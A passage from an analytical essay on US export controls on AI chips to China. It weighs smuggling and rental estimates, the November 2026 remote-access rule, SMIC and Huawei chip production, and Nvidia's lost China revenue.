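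Customs records are useful because they don't depend on journalists or prosecutors finding a case. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is well below 660,000, but it covers only the route through Malaysia.

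In SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (2026), Nanos, Patel and Sherman report that China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in server exports to China. Much of the gap could be innocent, because China classifies imports by where they were made, while Taiwan classifies exports by where it sends them. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

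Their better evidence is the price of servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia, which averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each. That suggests many contain AI chips. They value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, and say that over 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The second figure rests partly on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. A high price also doesn't show whether a server was licensed, and Washington has allowed some H200 sales since January 2026. The customs data is therefore good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but can't reliably show its exact size.

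### Why smuggling grew in 2025

Epoch AI's median estimates are that 159,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. About three-quarters of that smuggling therefore took place in 2025, when Biden was president for less than three weeks. But the demand came largely from his October 2023 ban on the H800, so Trump isn't responsible for all of it.

The estimated number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000, and the average chip was about 1.8 times as powerful because smugglers had moved on to Blackwells. Better chips therefore contributed slightly more to the growth in smuggled computing power than extra chips did, which means that much of the increase had nothing to do with either president.

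The April 2025 ban on the H20 also contributed by cutting off a legal supply. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of chips over the next three months, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. That is only about 9 percent of the estimate for the year, though the newspaper surely missed some. The Supermicro scheme allegedly began in 2024, so the ban can't have been its original cause.

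Enforcement was already weak under Biden. CNAS found that BIS's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms, even after the agency took on the chip rules and sanctions against Russia in 2022. Smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit in just three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce export controls. Trump's White House asked Congress to raise the agency's total budget from $191 million to $313 million for 2026, but BIS was losing experienced staff.

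Trump's clearest contribution was to drop the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 without a replacement ready. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, including in the Southeast Asian countries that smugglers allegedly used. The administration did not impose licence requirements on Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia until eighteen months later.

### Renting chips abroad

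These estimates exclude chips that Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips and more than its estimate for chips China has obtained from domestic chipmakers.

ChinaTalk calls its rental figure "the mother of all uncertainties". To estimate it, ChinaTalk adds up the data centres that Chinese companies are known or thought to use, then multiplies the total to allow for others. The largest unknown is a cluster that Oracle runs in Johor, Malaysia, for ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their computing serves Chinese customers, but none would say.

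Sources also disagree about how useful this compute is to China. ChinaTalk says long-distance delays probably rule out large-scale training. This is unconvincing, because the chips that must constantly exchange results are all in the same place, and engineers in China only need to send instructions and data. One reader of the ChinaTalk article objected that China's own restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle.

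Renting does have one advantage for Washington, since it can cut off access to a rented chip later. Writing for CNAS, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have argued that America should rent chips to China instead of selling them. But their argument is for supervised renting, and until recently the government had no reliable way to know who the customers were. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, but the requirement never took effect.

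### The November 2026 rule

The Trump administration restricted remote access in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule would prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing limits. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule for BIS.

The rule affects renting indirectly, by controlling the supply of chips to data centres. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in China or certain other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. That equals roughly 760 H100s, very few by the standards of modern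 AI. An owner can't stay under the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several sites, because linked data centres count as one.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to any business that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned customers. BIS included claims about the legality of earlier rentals that Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable", so some past arrangements may have been legally riskier than companies assumed.

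The rule seems to have had an immediate effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that banks paused loans for related projects, and that some data centre owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

Rhodium Group compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. It estimates that the American lead in 2027 would be about 6 times without tougher measures and 12 times with them. For the lead to double, Chinese companies would have to lose about half the compute they would otherwise have. This is plausible, since smuggled and rented chips make up about half of ChinaTalk's total for China. The higher estimate assumes a crackdown on smuggling and an end to H200 licences as well as the new rule, so it is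 not a forecast for the rule alone.

The size of the American lead in 2030 depends mostly on how many chips China can make for itself. Under strict enforcement, the lead would be 17-fold if Chinese production grows slowly and 5-fold if it grows quickly. In Rhodium's other scenario, Chinese companies can rent from large American cloud providers, and the lead falls from 7-fold in 2027 to either 5-fold or 3-fold by 2030. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two scenarios, partly because the administration fears Chinese retaliation.

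### Failed controls or weak enforcement?

The controls can still hinder companies that buy smuggled chips. These chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, so the same money buys fewer of them. Huang told shareholders in June 2026 that data centres built with smuggled chips will fail because Nvidia won't support or repair them (The Next Web, 2026). He had an obvious interest in saying so, and customers would be unlikely to keep paying such prices for chips that didn't work. But the lack of support probably makes large clusters harder to run.

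There is also evidence against a severe shortage. CNAS cites a Financial Times report from September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which would be surprising if the controls had made them very scarce. However, the report came before the demand for computing that followed DeepSeek's R1.

The smuggling cases suggest that better enforcement would work. Two buyers account for about nine-tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's list, and each allegedly bought billions of dollars' worth of servers from a small number of suppliers. Even a small agency could watch buyers of that size. The list may exaggerate this concentration, since large cases attract more attention, and stopping one large buyer might only send its customers to smaller ones. But the US government took eighteen months to blacklist Megaspeed, so it had not yet enforced the controls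 as well as it could.

Renting was probably the largest leak. Unlike smuggling, it was mostly legal, and neither administration had changed that, although Biden's officials had known about the problem since at least January 2024. Critics are right that the controls as Biden left them let China get a great deal of computing power. But the evidence doesn't show that such controls can't work, because until November 2026 the US government left renting largely unrestricted and spent very little on catching smugglers.

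## Huawei's chips and the sales American firms lost

Chinese companies that can't smuggle or rent enough Nvidia chips can buy Huawei's. Critics such as ITIF therefore think the controls backfired, because they gave Huawei a protected market and cost American companies revenue that would have paid for research. Tech Policy Press adds that the controls helped convince Chinese firms that self-sufficiency "was no longer optional".

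The argument holds only if Huawei gained more from the ban on Nvidia's chips than it lost from the bans on chipmaking machines and memory. American firms must also have lost enough sales to slow American research.

### How SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips without EUV

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while SMIC's best machines use 193. At 193 nanometres, the finest lines of a 7-nanometre chip blur together if SMIC prints them all at once. SMIC therefore divides a dense layer among several masks and exposes the wafer once for each, putting each new set of lines in the gaps between the earlier ones. TSMC had already made its first 7-nanometre chips this way, without EUV.

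Every extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres, so the factory produces fewer wafers and more of its chips have defects. Larger chips are more likely to have them. In the simplest model, the yield (the share of chips that work) is e^(−DA), where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. If D were 0.2, 82 percent of one-square-centimetre chips would work, but only 26 percent of 6.65-square-centimetre ones. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, contains two pieces of silicon (dies) of that larger size. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to about 4 square centimetres in the newer Ascend 950 to improve the yield, which in this example would rise to 45 percent.

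In August 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. The phone proved that SMIC could make such chips in commercial quantities. Klement (2026), in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, also treats it as proof that the controls had failed to keep advanced chip technology from China. But a phone processor measures only about one square centimetre, so the phone was poor evidence that SMIC could make large AI chips economically. The October 2022 rules can't have prompted the breakthrough, because the analysis firm TechInsights had already found 7-nanometre SMIC chips in a bitcoin-mining machine from 2021.

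SMIC has since improved, partly by running foreign machines beyond their rated specifications, according to Foreign Policy In Focus. Its best process in mass production in 2026 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres before 2030, while TSMC plans to reach 1.6 nanometres by 2028. The controls on machines have therefore kept SMIC well behind TSMC, though they haven't stopped it from improving.

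### The chips TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei also obtained dies made by TSMC, which the first Trump administration had barred in 2020 from supplying it. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a TSMC die. Investigators traced the order to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had bought the dies as an ordinary customer. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, puts the total at nearly three million dies in 2023 and 2024. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he suspects that SMIC made few, if any, of the dies in Huawei's best chips up to 2025. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so three million would be enough for about 1.5 million of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced only 800,000 Ascend chips of all kinds in 2025. The 910C is therefore weak evidence that the controls created a capable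 Chinese industry, and better evidence that the Biden administration enforced them badly.

BIS responded in January 2025 with the rule on customer checks, which required contract chipmakers to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer or a trusted packaging company vouched for it. The rule came too late to stop Huawei from getting the dies it already had.

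### Chip performance, output and market share

In a September 2026 comparison, Epoch AI found that Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the processing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as powerful as the 950 in the low-precision arithmetic that companies often use for inference. Huawei's software also makes the chips harder to use. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run.

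Huawei's chips compare better when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory, costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 would give 3.4 times as much processing power per dollar but the same memory speed per dollar. Inference often depends more on memory speed, so a Chinese company could sensibly buy the 950DT to serve its users even if it would be a poor choice for training.

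CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Nvidia's legal sales there have almost disappeared, so Huawei looks much stronger by market share than by the other two measures:

| Measure, 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
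| Processing power of best chip | About half an H100 (Ascend 950) | Nearly seven times an Ascend 950 (B300) |
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Position in China | Largest part of a domestic share of about 50 percent | Licensed H200 sales below $0.9 billion in the quarter to July |

Huawei's total output is therefore less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. McGuire reached a similar result in December 2025, when he argued against selling H200s to China. On his high assumptions, Huawei would produce 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. He thought Huawei would probably make 400,000 chips in 2025, with 800,000 as an aggressive case, but Epoch AI now estimates that it did make 800,000. Doubling the number of chips barely changes the comparison, because Nvidia makes so many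 more and each is far more powerful.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main bottleneck in Huawei's chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei can make only 240,000 of its 1.5 million chips in 2026 with Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, so Huawei designed them for the part of inference that needs memory speed least. About 430,000 depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and another 80,000 depend on newly smuggled HBM.

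Chinese firms had bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before Biden's December 2024 ban took effect, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. An earlier ban would have hurt Huawei sooner. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so the ban is having its greatest effect nearly two years after Biden left office.

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. By 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, it could reach 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but up to twenty times Huawei's output in 2026. These are forecasts of theoretical processing power. Huawei may get more from its chips by connecting thousands of them in one system, but it hasn't published the figures needed to judge how well this works.

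Still, Huawei almost certainly outsells Nvidia in China. Even at an average of $10,000 each, 1.5 million chips would bring in $15 billion a year, or nearly $4 billion a quarter, which is more than four times Nvidia's licensed H200 sales. Counting smuggled Nvidia chips would narrow that lead. Huawei may also lead because its main rival has left the market, and McGuire notes that it can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand.

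China's share of the world's computing power is also modest. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of large AI clusters by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, put it at about 15 percent, compared with 75 percent for the United States. The survey covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and Chinese companies have reasons to keep their clusters secret, so China's true share could be higher.

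Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, reports the opposite view, that Chinese companies benefited from the restrictions. American Affairs describes a network around Huawei of roughly two thousand companies and about thirty organisations that work on advanced lithography. That network may well remove some chokepoints, but it had not yet removed the two that matter most for AI chips, HBM and EUV.

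### What Nvidia lost

Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent at the start of Biden's term to 50 percent. This sounds like a disaster, but Nvidia's sales in China were growing at the time. edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, which reproduces part of Nvidia's annual report, gives its revenue from customers with headquarters in China:

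| Nvidia's financial year | Revenue from Chinese customers | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| To January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20 percent |
| To January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19 percent |
| To January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9 percent |

Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers doubled in Biden's last year, and their share of its total revenue hardly changed. McGuire puts China's share before the controls at 20 to 25 percent, so the first two and a half years of controls reduced it by a few percentage points at most. The figures cover all products, including gaming chips, and some of the hardware may have gone to Chinese companies' sites abroad. Nvidia would surely have sold more without the controls, but it didn't lose the Chinese market under Biden.

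The heavy losses came after Trump's officials stopped H20 sales in April 2025. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to 27 April, and a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it no longer needed. H20 revenue fell by $4 billion in the following quarter, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's results. Nvidia estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion that year but could reach little of it. The company warned in its August filing, quoted in Fortune (2025), that without an approved competitive product it would "effectively be foreclosed" from China's market for data-centre computing.

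Trump's later concessions brought in very little revenue. Nvidia earned about $60 million from the H20 licences of August 2025, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of the same annual report. In February 2026 it received a licence for "small amounts" of H200s, but didn't know whether China would let them in. Some did arrive, but Nvidia said in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that H200s for China had made up less than 1 percent of its $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to July. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be fewer than 30,000 chips, compared with the exports of three million in a year that McGuire had worried about.

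By a rough estimate, Nvidia lost at most about $27 billion in sales to Chinese customers in the year to January 2026. Those sales would have reached about $47 billion if they had grown as fast as its other sales. The real loss was smaller, because Nvidia was short of supply and could sell much of its production elsewhere. It was still short in August 2026, when it told investors that supply would limit its growth until at least early 2028. It also said the H200s it was shipping to China earned lower margins than its business as a whole.

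Nvidia's total revenue rose by 65 percent that year, to $215.9 billion. In the quarter to October 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, 103 percent more than a year earlier. Its forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter includes no revenue from data-centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Nvidia hasn't cut its research spending either. That spending fell from 9.9 percent of revenue in the year to January 2025 to 8.6 percent the next year, but because revenue grew, this works out to a rise from about $13 billion to $19 billion. In the quarter to October 2026 alone, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, so it isn't short of money for research. The second half of the backfire argument therefore fails for Nvidia, at least during the AI boom. If demand collapsed, the loss of China would matter more.

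### What other American suppliers lost

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a staff study that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published in April 2024, examined American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. These suppliers' shares fell relative to the market, losing about $130 billion in total value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing declined. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover, and the study found no sign that they replaced the lost business at home or in friendly countries.

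In an essay for the Asia Society, Paul Triolo uses the study to argue that the controls will "cripple" American makers of chip machinery. The study is good evidence of real costs, but it covers export controls on Chinese companies generally, including those from Trump's first term. A fall in share prices also reflects investors' expectations, which may turn out to be wrong. Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, earned 37 percent of its revenue in China in its 2024 financial year, up from 27 percent the year before, because Chinese factories were buying large numbers of machines that were still legal to sell to them. Some of those purchases were probably stockpiling, so the losses may have come later.

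Klement cites a European Commission study finding that American chip exports to China fell by 22 to 36 percent since 2020, and argues that suppliers in other countries took much of the business. This is a stronger objection to the controls than Nvidia's losses, because a control that only moves a sale from an American company to a foreign one costs America money without slowing China. The objection applies mainly to goods that other countries also make, and much less to Nvidia's best chips. ITIF (2025) modelled losses for the whole American chip industry, but it assumed a complete break with China, which goes far beyond the actual controls.

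### Would open sales have slowed Huawei?

Beijing's push for self-sufficiency began in 2014, long before Biden's rules. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate of more than $150 billion in state support from 2014 to 2030. Huawei launched its first Ascend chips before Biden took office. It turned to SMIC because Trump's 2020 rule had cut it off from TSMC, not because Nvidia had stopped selling to China.

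Nvidia also kept selling chips in China while Huawei grew. Until April 2025, Chinese companies could legally buy first the H800 and then the H20, and they bought a lot of them. This suggests that access to Nvidia's chips was not enough to hold Huawei back. Critics can fairly reply that the H20 was a weakened chip and that buyers knew Washington might ban it at any time, so they had a reason to prepare an alternative.

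In the summer of 2025 Beijing began to turn Nvidia away. Regulators questioned the company about alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged Chinese firms from buying it. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. That was plausible in 2025, but Trump approved the much better H200 that December and sales were still tiny by the following summer. This was partly because the American licences covered small quantities and the chips carried a 25 percent tariff. But Rhodium Group also describes Beijing as trying to do without American chips to make China self-reliant. If that is right, Beijing is partly responsible for Huawei's protected market, and an American offer to sell more chips wouldn't necessarily end it.

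Some analysts doubt that unrestricted chip sales would have weakened Chinese rivals. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points to Tesla, which greatly strengthened China's electric-car suppliers and also trained workers who later joined its competitors. The comparison is imperfect because Tesla built its cars in China, while Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and Chinese engineers learn less from using a finished chip than from helping to make one.

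A better reason for doubt is that Huawei is short of memory and manufacturing capacity, not customers. Banning Nvidia's chips sends more buyers to Huawei, but the company can't make more chips for them until Chinese factories produce more HBM and SMIC improves its yields. The controls on chipmaking machines and memory slow both, so for now they probably hurt Huawei more than the chip bans help it.

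The controls could help Huawei more later, especially by improving its software. According to Epoch AI, Chinese laboratories that have to use Ascend chips find faults in Huawei's programming tools. Huawei can then fix them, making the chips more attractive to the next customer. DeepSeek's work to run V4 on Ascend is an early example. Nvidia built its advantage in much the same way. The best open AI models are Chinese, and Nvidia warns in its annual report that open models could reduce demand for its products if developers run them on competitors' chips. Unrestricted Nvidia sales would probably have slowed Huawei's software progress, because Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

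The same thing may now be happening with smaller Chinese chip designers. The November 2026 rule made it harder for them to use foreign contract chipmakers, and within days Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reported that the designers were working more closely with Chinese manufacturers. Industry insiders expected the rule to disrupt supply in the short term, and thought its effect would depend partly on whether Chinese factories had enough capacity. Those factories also have to serve Huawei. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead.

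Washington could have kept the controls on chipmaking machines and memory while selling China better chips, which is close to what ITIF recommends. This might have slowed Huawei's software and kept more revenue in America, but it would have given Chinese companies the computing power the controls were meant to deny them. McGuire estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. Selling enough chips to hold Huawei back would therefore have meant giving up most of America's lead in computing power to prevent Huawei from eroding it later.
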